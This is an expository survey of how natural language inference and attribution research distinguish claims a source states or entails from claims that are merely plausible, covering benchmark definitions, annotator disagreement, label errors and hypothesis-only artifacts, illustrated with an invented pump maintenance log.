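# Teaching language models to separate what a source entails from what is merely plausible

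## What a source states, entails, implies and merely makes plausible

People use language models to summarise documents and answer questions about them. The output can contain a claim that sounds right, and may even be true, but that nothing in the document supports. Two lines of research are relevant to this problem. In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Research on attribution concerns the link between a statement and a passage that supports it. The two literatures use different names for the same things. Here, the *claim* is the statement being checked (in NLI, the "hypothesis"), and the *source* is the text it is checked against (in NLI, the "premise" or just the "text"). A *checker* is any model or program that decides whether a source supports a claim.

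Take this invented entry from a maintenance log:

> The pump was inspected on 3 March. The technician realised that the seal had failed. Two of the four valves were tested. On 4 March the pressure fell below 2 bar.

Here are six claims that a summary of the log might contain, each with its relation to the log.

| Claim | Relation to the log |
|---|---|
| The pump was inspected on 3 March. | stated |
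| The seal had failed. | entailed |
| The pressure fell below 3 bar. | entailed |
| Two valves were not tested. | implicated |
| The failed seal caused the pressure drop. | plausible but unsupported |
| The pressure stayed above 2 bar throughout 4 March. | contradicted |

A source *states* a claim when it contains the claim in the same or equivalent words. It *entails* a claim when it does not state it but the claim must be true if the source is, given the meanings of the words and basic shared facts such as the calendar. People can only realise things that are true, so the source entails the claim about the seal. It also entails the claim about the pressure, because any pressure under 2 bar is also under 3 bar. Here, "fall below 3 bar" means drop to some value under 3 bar, even if the pressure did not start above 3. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal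 Formalism* (2026) describes entailment using possible worlds. Once we fix what "thin" and "overweight" mean, Tom is not overweight in any possible world where he is thin.

A source *implicates* a claim when the author's wording suggests it, but the author could withdraw the suggestion without contradiction. The log suggests that two of the four valves went untested, because someone who had tested all four would normally have written "all four". But the next line could be "The other two were tested after lunch" without contradicting the log.

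The claim about the cause is *plausible but unsupported*, which means that general knowledge makes it likely but the source neither states nor entails it. Seals hold pressure, and the pressure fell a day after this one failed. But a stuck valve or an operator draining the system on purpose would also explain the drop. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes plausibility in this sense as a matter of how likely something is in the world. It does not follow the rules of entailment. "A baby is in a shoebox" entails "a person is in a shoebox", and the same holds for any container. But it is plausible that a baby fits inside a shoebox and not plausible that a person does.

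### Commitments of the author and guesses of the reader

The labels above owe much to *Local Textual Inference* (Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, 2005), which sorts inferences from a text into entailments, conventional implicatures and conversational implicatures, and adds a less clearly bounded class that rests on general world knowledge.

A source's entailments follow from what its author asserts. If Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, then he was in Baghdad on Sunday night. If Bill murdered John, then Bill killed John. Negation reverses the direction, so "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John", but not the other way around. This matters when people or models shorten texts, because removing a detail can produce a claim the source doesn't entail. "The pump was inspected on 3 March" entails "The pump was inspected", but "The pump was not inspected on 3 March" does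 not entail "The pump was not inspected", because someone may have inspected it on another day. Single words can also break the pattern, since a clever spy is a spy but an alleged spy may not be.

A conventional implicature commits the writer to something that isn't the main point of the sentence. Zaenen and colleagues compare "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" with "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy". The first commits the writer to Ames's success, while the second only attributes that claim to the press. The two sentences look almost alike, but a summariser who swaps one opening for the other changes who vouches for the claim.

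"Realise" belongs in this class too. Someone who writes "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" is as firmly committed to Bush being right as someone who writes "Kerry realized that Bush was right". Linguists distinguish such cases from ordinary entailments because the commitment survives negation. The failed seal is therefore a conventional implicature of the log under the 2005 scheme. The difference hardly matters to someone checking a summary, since the log cannot be true unless the seal had failed. Zaenen and colleagues wanted systems to use such material in the same way as assertions. It is simplest to count it as entailed, and to keep "implicated" for suggestions that the author can take back.

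A conversational implicature is something a statement suggests but the speaker can still deny. "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that I read it, but I can add that I played tennis instead. Zaenen and colleagues proposed accepting the standard cases as inferences when a test supplies only a single sentence, but keeping them separate in richer tasks. Summarisation is a richer task because the source is a whole document, and its author may well withdraw later what an earlier sentence suggested.

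Telling what a sentence commits its author to from what it only suggests takes detailed knowledge of words. *Computing relative polarity for textual inference* (Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, 2006) turned some of that knowledge into a procedure. Each verb has an entry for its effect on the clause below it in positive and negative contexts. "Manage to" passes the polarity on unchanged, and "forget to" reverses it. The program starts at the top of a sentence and works down. In "Ed didn't manage to remember to open the door", "didn't" makes the polarity negative and the two verbs pass it on, so the result is that Ed did not open the door. "Refuse to" supports an inference only in positive contexts. If Ed refused to participate, he did not participate, but if he did *not* refuse, nothing follows about whether he did. A reader may feel entitled to infer that he took part, yet the speaker could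 add that he was not even eligible. Nairn and colleagues drew their line between what an author is committed to and what a reader feels entitled to infer, though they found some cases hard to decide.

World knowledge complicates these distinctions. Even reading a log requires knowing the calendar, and Zaenen and colleagues thought it pointless to forbid facts such as Baghdad being in Iraq, though they wanted a clearer account of which facts count. They objected to test items that went well beyond such facts. In one item, the source said that hippos often come into conflict with people, and the official answer was "true" for the claim that a hippopotamus attacks a human. But "attack" is more specific than "conflict", so the source does not entail the claim. In another, a statement attributed to al Qaida "claimed" a kidnapping in Riyadh, and the official answer accepted the kidnapping as a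 fact.

### What "textual entailment" has meant

Both items came from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out the task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A source entailed a claim if people with ordinary background knowledge would take the claim to follow from it. Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark a pair as true even where the inference was "very probable (but not completely certain)". One source described a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the claim was that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers marked the pair true, though they conceded that the cardinal might in theory have died of his wounds in 1994.

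The wording that became standard made this tolerance explicit. According to *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), from NIST, the US standards institute that hosted later rounds, a source entails a claim if a typical human reader would infer that the claim is "most likely true". In *Recognizing textual entailment* (2009), Dagan, Dolan and colleagues wrote of what one can "plausibly" infer.

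Under that definition, the pump log "entails" that the failed seal caused the pressure drop, because a typical reader would probably infer that it most likely did. The causal claim therefore gets the same label as the seal failure itself. The NIST guidelines added a safeguard that background knowledge may help establish a claim but must not be enough to establish it without the source. This excludes "Pumps move fluids", which anyone would accept without reading the log. It doesn't exclude the causal claim, because nobody would believe anything about this particular seal without having read the log. The definition is most permissive towards claims that connect the source's own facts, and fluent summaries contain many such claims.

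The organisers had search engines and question answering in mind. If someone asks what Peugeot makes, a news item about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory is a good answer, so a definition that rejected it would have been useless to them. A loose standard does less harm when the user can see the retrieved text and judge it.

The large datasets that followed set a stricter standard for entailment. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed workers a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and asked them to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave animals outdoors as an example of definitely true, puppies running to catch a stick as possibly true, and pets sitting on a couch as definitely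 false. The dataset labels these captions entailment, neutral and contradiction, and contains some 570,000 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, extended the method to ten genres of speech and writing. For entailment, they asked workers for a sentence that was "definitely correct", and they described an entailed claim as one that is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the source is true.

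Under this wording, the claim about what caused the pressure drop is neutral because it might be correct. That is an improvement, but workers could use what they knew about the world, so "definitely" meant definite to them, and raters did not always agree. One worker paired the source "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the claim that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. The final label was neutral, but one of the four people who checked the pair chose entailment. The neutral label is also very broad. It covers both the claim that the failed seal caused the drop, which is likely, and "The pump is green", for which there is no evidence in the log. A checker can't learn that difference from the three labels alone.

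Two statements contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic, which can both be true if they describe different events. They dealt with this by tying both sentences in a pair to one photograph. Likewise, the sixth claim about the pump contradicts the log only if it concerns the same pump.

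Some recent schemes split the labels further, but they define "implied" differently. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), a conclusion is "implied" when it is a natural next step that the premise does not establish. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), which introduced a dataset with four labels, an "implied entailment" is definitely correct but takes some extra thought to recognize. The cause of the pressure drop is "implied" only in the first sense. A summary that contains the phrase "the log implies" is therefore close to useless unless its reader knows which sense the writer meant.

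### Would infer, or would be justified in inferring

Would it not be easier to borrow a definition from logic? In 2018 Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, worked through the candidates and rejected them. Suppose that a source entails a claim whenever the source cannot be true while the claim is false. A source that contradicts itself then entails everything, since it cannot be true at all, and every source entails every tautology. A few axioms also entail any theorem that follows from them, including theorems that no reader could prove. And "There are Algerians in Paris" fails to entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country. (The definition of "entailed" given earlier lets this last pair through, on the assumption that the location of Paris is a basic shared fact.)

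So Korman and colleagues started from the RTE definition and repaired it with counterexamples. Two of the repairs matter most.

The first concerns "would infer". If a source states that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath, it surely supports the claim that he does not suffer from ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. Yet hardly any reader would infer this, since most people have never heard of the condition. The standard is what readers would be *justified* in inferring, whether or not they think of it.

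The second problem is with the phrase "most likely true". Suppose a source states that John entered a raffle with a million tickets. Readers would be justified in inferring that he most probably lost, but the source does not entail that he lost, because somebody wins and nothing in the source rules John out. Korman and colleagues therefore dropped the reference to probability. On their definition, a source textually entails a claim if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim itself from what the source expresses. They made the definition relative to a group of readers, because a chemist may be justified in inferring more than a layperson from a sentence about ferrous sulfate heptahydrate.

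The raffle is the best argument available against treating likelihood as support, and it also applies to the pump's failed seal. A reader of the log may conclude that the seal was probably the cause, but not that it *was* the cause.

The definition is still looser than ideal for checking summaries. Korman and colleagues count "Some of the passengers died in the crash" as entailed by "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived", although the source would also be true if everyone had survived. By that reasoning the log entails that two valves went untested. They also cite with approval an RTE item that pairs a source calling Yemen an Arab, Islamic and sovereign state with the claim that its national language is Arabic. It is hard to see why a reader may infer this outright when odds of a million to one are not enough in the raffle. The definition seems to depend heavily on the word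 "justified", which different readers will interpret differently.

Their paper also shows that more text can remove an entailment, so an excerpt may support a claim that the full document contradicts. In the children's book *The Giving Tree*, "And the tree was happy" supports the claim that the tree was happy until one reads the next sentence, "But not really."

### The "According to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework with a test that people without training in linguistics can apply. A system produces a sentence *s* and points to a passage *P*. The sentence passes if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

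Sentences in a conversation are rarely complete enough to test on their own. In the running example of Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "He was 25 years old." This reply doesn't identify "he", and replacing "he" with "George Harrison" still leaves out the time, which matters because he was 25 for only one year. The full version is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues call this the sentence's *explicature*, a paraphrase that makes sense without the conversation and is true under exactly the same conditions as the original was within it.

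The source comes in only at this stage. It is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968. It doesn't give his age. A reader has to subtract one date from the other and assume that "his" in "his debut solo album" refers to Harrison, but the answer is 25 and the sentence passes. In the terms used for the pump, the paragraph entails the sentence.

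Annotators judged each output in two steps. They first decided whether they could understand it without seeing the source. The source was hidden at first because readers tend to use it to make sense of unclear sentences. If they understood the output, they then read the source and judged whether it fully supported *all* of the output. They could assume nothing beyond what the text conveyed, and had to reject output that was misleading, lacked important context or changed even small details. In one case, a system named Ann Veneman as the winner of an award, but the passage used only "she" and "Veneman". Three of five annotators rejected the answer.

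The test gives clear results for most of the claims about the pump. "According to the log, the seal had failed" is fine, but anyone reading the log would object to "According to the log, the failed seal caused the pressure drop." The claim about the valves is harder to judge. Many people would accept "According to the log, two valves were not tested" in conversation, and a careful annotator would lean towards rejecting it only because of the ban on further assumptions.

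In the pair of sentences about Ames, "According to the press" attributes the claim to the press without committing the speaker to it. The AIS test aptly uses the same construction, so a hearer can affirm "According to *P*, *s*" while believing that *P* is wrong.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

An answer is *faithful* if its source supports every claim in it, and *factually correct* if its claims are true in the world, whatever the source contains. Rashkin and colleagues report an example of an answer that is factually correct but unfaithful. The question was which musical contains the song "You'll Never Walk Alone", and the human-written reference answer said that it comes from the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical *Carousel*. The date is right, but the source passage, which was about supporters of Liverpool football club, named the musical without giving its date.

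People often add such details. In a widely used set of news articles with reference summaries, annotators found that only 54% of the summaries they could interpret were fully attributable to the article. One summary said that Blackpool were bottom of the league table, which the article never mentioned, though sports readers may well have known it.

A claim can also be false even though the source supports it. If the gauge on the pump was broken and the pressure never dropped, a faithful summary of the log will contain a falsehood. Zaenen and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming a trustworthy author, and Rashkin and colleagues left the quality of the source to separate measures. Both choices seem right, since a checker with only the log cannot find out that the gauge was broken. If an engineer later took the pump apart and proved that the seal did cause the drop, that claim would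 turn out to be true and the engineer's report would support it, but the log still would not.

A single sentence can mix the two kinds of claim. "The seal failed, which caused the pressure to fall below 2 bar" contains three *atomic claims*, the smallest pieces that can be judged separately: the seal failed, the pressure fell below 2 bar, and the failure caused the drop. The log supports the first two but not the causal claim, so the whole output fails under AIS.

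Papers differ in how much inference they allow in a "faithful" answer. In the evaluation prompt from *Averaging Bias* (2026), a summary sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim in it, and the evaluator must reject doubtful cases. *COMPREHEND* (2026), which applies the word to general prompts that stand in for more specific ones, gives full credit for anything the specific prompt clearly implies. The claim about the untested valves would probably fail under the first rule and pass under the second. The *COMPREHEND* prompt also does not penalize omissions. By that standard, "The pump was inspected on 3 March" is a fully faithful summary of the log, even though it leaves out the failed seal.

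These distinctions matter most to an *overseer*, a person who must judge or approve something based on a report about evidence. For example, a plant manager may have to decide whether to restart the pump with only a summary of the log. If the summary gives the failed seal as the cause of the pressure drop, the manager may replace the seal and restart the pump without ever asking about the valves. Anyone reading the log itself would notice within seconds that nobody recorded a cause. But in the summary, the sentence about the cause looks just like the sentence about the inspection date, so the manager has to rely on the writer to have separated what the log states from what it only makes plausible.

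## How far human readers agree on what a text supports

Models learn to separate supported claims from unsupported ones largely from examples that people have labelled, and researchers test checkers against the same kind of labels. Both uses assume that people agree on the labels. If two careful readers of the pump log disagree about whether it supports "Two valves were not tested", it is unclear what a model should learn from that example or how to grade its answer.

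Dataset builders have usually treated disagreement between readers as noise. They collect a few labels for each pair of texts and keep only the majority label. That is reasonable if disagreement decreases as more people judge the same pair.

### Fifty readers, then a hundred

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* that disagreements between readers often persist. They took 100 pairs of source and claim from each of five datasets, including an RTE collection and the datasets of Bowman and Williams, and showed each pair to 50 people online. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", using the centre for claims that the source leaves open. After removing unreliable raters and correcting for differences in how people used the slider, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

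Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement about a pair was only noise around a single value or came from people reading the pair in different ways, which could split the ratings into two clusters. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. A single curve was enough for most pairs. But for 20% of pairs, the second model had another cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight, and where the two models differed, the extra clusters usually improved the predictions. For one such pair, the judgment depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

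More context did not make raters agree more. In a smaller experiment, raters saw two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory because longer texts are more tiring to judge. It is still discouraging for anyone checking summaries, because the source texts are usually longer than a paragraph.

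Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, raised the number of labels per pair to 100 and kept the three usual categories. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 pairs from the Bowman and Williams collections. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had backed the majority label, so the pairs are hard and the results do not apply to ordinary ones. Workers first had to label five easy pairs correctly, and about 40% failed. Nie and colleagues also mixed in pairs with known answers and blocked anyone who got too many of them wrong.

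With 100 labels per pair, the majority label changed for 25% of the pairs from Bowman's dataset and 32% of those from Williams's. The new annotators largely agreed on some pairs. One source described a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim was that she was listening to music. Three of the five original annotators had chosen entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, which allows for the possibility that nothing was playing. Other pairs still divided the annotators. When the source described a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, 50 people thought it followed that the person was "falling to safety", and 50 thought it did not.

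### What a majority label hides

Suppose 100 people read the pump log, and 55 accept "Two valves were not tested" as supported while 45 reject it. The dataset will label the claim "supported", just as it would if 95 had accepted it. A checker that answers "not supported" then gets no credit, although 45 readers gave the same answer.

Most datasets do not have 100 labels per item, which makes matters worse. If a dataset builder asks five people drawn at random from the same population, their majority may differ from that of the population. The chance of this follows from the binomial distribution:

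| Split among all readers | Majority label | Chance that five readers produce the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | supported | 0.1% |
| 75 to 25 | supported | 10% |
| 55 to 45 | supported | 41% |

The label in the last row is not much better than a coin toss, but in the published dataset it looks the same as the label in the first row.

### Why readers disagree

*Human label variation* is disagreement between annotators who have valid reasons for choosing different labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) traces it to ambiguity, differences in interpretation and factors specific to the annotator. Annotators can also disagree because of mistakes, and the labels alone do not show which of these causes is responsible.

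Ambiguous wording is the easiest cause of disagreement to demonstrate. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 source-claim pairs. Linguists gave 35.2% of them more than one label because the wording has several readings. In one pair, the source is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and the claim is that the cat was not hit. Of nine crowd workers, seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction. When "I'm afraid" became "I'm worried", all nine chose neutral, and when it became "I'm sorry to share that", all nine chose contradiction. Across the ambiguous pairs, spelling out the reading raised agreement from 0.12 to 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Liu and colleagues deliberately looked for ambiguity, so we can't infer from their result how much ordinary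 disagreement comes from it. But the result does suggest that phrasing each claim in a summary to have only one reading would be a simple remedy.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) looked for plain errors by having four annotators label 500 ChaosNLI pairs and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any explanation for it, and 37.6% of the pairs had at least one such error. For example, one source said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and an annotator marked "can cost as much as $5" as entailed, apparently after misreading cents as dollars.

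Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped explanations rejected by the annotators who wrote them. It reached 0.69 when they kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of that second rise is automatic, because removing labels that others reject is bound to increase agreement. Even then, each pair of texts had 1.28 different labels on average.

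*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) examines complement coercion, which occurs in sentences such as "She began the book", where the reader has to supply an activity, most likely reading. Annotators disagreed because some had difficulty imagining a different scenario, although typically only one label was correct. Readers who think of only one scenario that fits the source can mistake a plausible claim for an entailed one. If most readers make the same mistake, a majority vote will confirm it.

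Readers also differ in how much evidence they want before they call a claim supported, even if they understand the claim in the same way. According to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), the four VariErr annotators used the three labels in different proportions on the same pairs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to estimate stable differences between annotators separately from the difficulty of each item. Vague instructions probably add to these differences. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave raters only light instructions because they wanted to capture the inferences people make naturally, so some of the disagreement they found may come from raters having to decide for themselves how much evidence to require.

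Readers who share a threshold can still disagree because their background knowledge differs. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the example of an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest wearer of a green jacket in 1963 and had six of them by 1986. A model's summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the jacket goes to the winner of the Masters, so for them the article supports the claim, but other readers can't tell. The AIS test appeals to a "generic hearer", and Ding and colleagues object that real annotators know different things.

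### Labels for the unclear cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, tried to give disputed claims labels of their own. They collected 75 passages and ten summaries of each, written by ten different language models, and favoured passages whose summaries had divided existing checkers. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked every suspect stretch of text with one of three labels:

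- *Unwanted*: the passage contradicts the text, or the text is neither supported by the passage, inferable from it nor true.
- *Benign*: the text clearly goes beyond the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, and a reader would find it acceptable.
- *Questionable*: the text is not clearly unsupported, and "classification may differ depending on whom you ask".

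Each summary received the worst label given to any part of it, or "consistent" if the annotator marked nothing. Agreement on consistent versus unwanted was fairly good, with an alpha of 0.749. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third category, and to 0.582 with questionable as the third category and benign counted as consistent. These figures measure agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. When they worked alone in the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues encouraged annotators to keep labels they were confident in, but agreement after a discussion is still weak evidence that two new readers would agree.

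Annotators unsurprisingly struggled with "benign", since the label depends on what a reader would welcome. It also covers additions based on either logical reasoning or common sense, so "The seal had failed" and "The failed seal caused the pressure drop" could both be benign additions to a summary of the pump log. The log entails the first but only makes the second plausible, and the plant manager needs to know that difference.

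The ranking of models also depends on whether the middle labels, "questionable" and "benign", are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted text in 48% of its summaries and tied for third among the ten models. When questionable and benign text counted as well, the figure rose to 83% and the model came seventh.

### Faults in the benchmarks themselves

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined how often unclear cases and errors end up in the tests for checkers. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 claims, with their source documents, from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models judged every claim, and at least one model contradicted the human label on 40% of them. Three other model-based judges then assessed the reasoning behind the contradicting answers for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Human annotators inspected the 344 claims for which all three judges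 approved the reasoning.

Two annotators examined each of these claims, spending about four minutes per claim. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. Their agreement was only 52.4%. After a second review to remove mistakes, Seo and colleagues concluded that the original label was wrong for 117 claims, the model was wrong for 68, and 159 were ambiguous. The most common source of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect information in the document, such as a surname where the claim had a full name. The next most common were ambiguous language, missing background knowledge, and differences in numbers, such as 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the claim, in that order.

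Seo and colleagues moved the ambiguous claims into a separate dataset, GrayFacts, and corrected the wrong labels in the remainder, which they named ClearFacts. Models then scored higher on macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported claims. OpenAI's o1 went from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck, a small model trained as a checker, went from 73.4 to 81.2 but dropped from second place to fifth.

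Part of this rise comes from the method. Seo and colleagues flagged a claim only if a model had contradicted its label, so removing or relabelling the flagged claims was bound to raise the scores of similar models. They left the four screening models out of the ranking, but o1 may well tend to give the same answers. The same selection helps to explain why o1 scored only 9.4 on GrayFacts under the original labels, far below chance. The manual inspection, in which people confirmed that 117 labels were wrong, is therefore stronger evidence than the change in ranking.

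### Would stricter guidelines restore agreement?

Ding and colleagues think much of the trouble comes from vague definitions. In their dataset, VeriGray, a sentence is "Out-Dependent" if it follows from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators must cite a web page for that knowledge, so they no longer need to guess what a typical reader knows. The sentence about Nicklaus goes into this class, as do about 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences. Fewer than 1% are "Ambiguous", meaning different readings would lead to different labels.

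This definition improves on "benign" but still leaves some room for judgement. It treats knowledge of how people use language, including what they suggest without saying it, as part of every document. One annotator could therefore accept "Two valves were not tested" as supported by the log, while another might insist on strict logical implication. The two annotators had passed a quiz and reviewed each other's work, but errors still got through, and Ding and colleagues thank a colleague for correcting dozens of them.

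Some projects with firm rules report excellent agreement. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators who followed a fixed protocol reached a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98, but they were comparing answers with verified correct answers, which mostly tests factual correctness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) also reports strong agreement between two people, and warns that labels based on strict faithfulness produce many false alarms when the test is about factual correctness. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), three annotators judged whether answers were supported and reached a kappa of only 0.46, on a sample chosen to contain many doubtful answers.

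Guidelines can set the threshold for calling a claim supported and specify how much outside knowledge counts, and review catches many errors. But an overseer who has never seen the guidelines will still interpret "supported" in their own way.

### The highest accuracy a checker can be shown to have

A checker's measured accuracy is its agreement with the labels, so faults in the labels limit what a test can show. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues recruited a second large crowd to give 100 new labels to each of 200 pairs from each dataset. This crowd's majority matched the original five-person labels on 77.5% of the pairs from Bowman's dataset and 66% of those from Williams's. It matched the majority of the first large crowd on 94% and 86%. On these hard pairs, a checker that always agreed with the second crowd's majority would get the same low scores against the original labels.

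The counts from Seo and colleagues allow a similar estimate. A checker that judged every clear claim among the 1,749 correctly would still be marked wrong on the 117 whose original labels are mistaken, so it could score at most 93.3%. If it matched only half of the 159 ambiguous labels by chance, it would score about 89%. Seo and colleagues caution against applying their error rate to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the claims beforehand. On this set, though, a checker that scored 96% would have to be reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes, and a two-point gap between checkers scoring around 90% would mean very little.

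The best checker on FaithBench reached 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Disagreement among readers does not excuse this weak result, because the violations that checkers missed were mostly "unwanted" text, the category that people found easiest to tell from consistent text.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, like Nie and colleagues, propose testing models against the whole spread of human answers instead of the majority label. That would preserve the 55 to 45 split, and it suits a model meant to predict how people will read a text. It is less suitable for a checker that protects an overseer, because even if 55 readers out of 100 accept that the failed seal caused the pressure drop, the log still doesn't record a cause.

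## Training a classifier on labelled pairs of texts

NLI models are usually trained on many source-claim pairs, each with one correct label: entailment, neutral or contradiction. This method does not account for disagreement between readers.

For each pair, the model reads the source and the claim together and computes three scores, one per label. A function called softmax turns the scores *s* into probabilities that add up to 1:

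*p*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)

The training program then calculates the cross-entropy loss, which *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives as

loss = −Σⱼ *y*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

Here *y* is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other two, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label.

Suppose the source is the pump log and the claim is that the failed seal caused the pressure drop. The correct label is neutral. If the model's scores are 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −2 for contradiction, the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the loss is 1.33. If the model had given neutral a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11. The program changes the model's weights slightly so that the score for neutral rises and the other two fall. Entailment falls the most because its probability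 was the highest. The program goes through the whole dataset this way, often several times.

The loss depends only on the three probabilities, so a model that picks the right label without comparing the two texts can get the same loss as one that compares them. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the training pairs.

### What the crowdworkers wrote

The two datasets that shaped this research are SNLI, the Stanford corpus by Bowman and colleagues, and its successor MultiNLI, by Williams and colleagues. About 2,500 people wrote claims for SNLI, and 387 worked on MultiNLI. Each source has one claim per label, so the three labels are about equally common, and a model that always gives the same answer is right about a third of the time.

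To get neutral claims, the prompt asked workers for a sentence that "might be correct" about the situation. People given that request tend to write a likely embellishment, although the neutral label would also cover a sentence on an unrelated subject. One source describes children who tend gardens and gain a new appreciation of the land, and the neutral claim is that all of the children love working in their gardens. Another mentions 8 million dollars for emergency housing, and the neutral claim is that the money was still not enough. These datasets therefore contain many plausible but unsupported claims that are correctly labelled, which should make them good training material.

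Readers agreed least on the neutral label. In SNLI, Fleiss' kappa was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. Extra readers checked only about a tenth of the pairs in SNLI and only the development and test pairs in MultiNLI, so most training pairs have only the label their writer intended. Among the checked pairs, most readers did not choose the writer's label in 7 to 9% of cases, and there is no reason to expect the unchecked pairs to be better.

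### Right answers without the source

In 2018 two groups trained classifiers on the claims alone, without the sources, to see how often they could predict the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network. MultiNLI has one test set with the same genres as the training data ("matched") and one with different genres ("mismatched").

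| Dataset | Always the commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Nobody can know whether a claim follows from a source without reading the source, so a classifier that sees only the claim has to guess. General knowledge might help it a little, but most of its advantage over chance seems to come from the habits of the people who wrote the claims. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, so "animal", "outdoors" and "at least" are signs of that label. For contradiction, they wrote "nobody" and "no", or described someone as sleeping. For neutral, they added adjectives, superlatives, purposes and causes. When the source described a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was doing it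 to help provide for her family. Length is also a clue. The median neutral claim in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed claims have seven or fewer. The SNLI instructions probably encouraged some of these habits, since their example about two dogs also used general words for entailment and a purpose for neutral.

In MultiNLI, "because" is one of the strongest signs of a neutral claim. A classifier that relies on this association would correctly label "The pressure fell because the seal had failed" as neutral if the source log didn't record the cause, but it might just as readily do so if the log did.

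Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into an easy part, which their classifier had labelled correctly without the source, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. The best of three models that could see both texts scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

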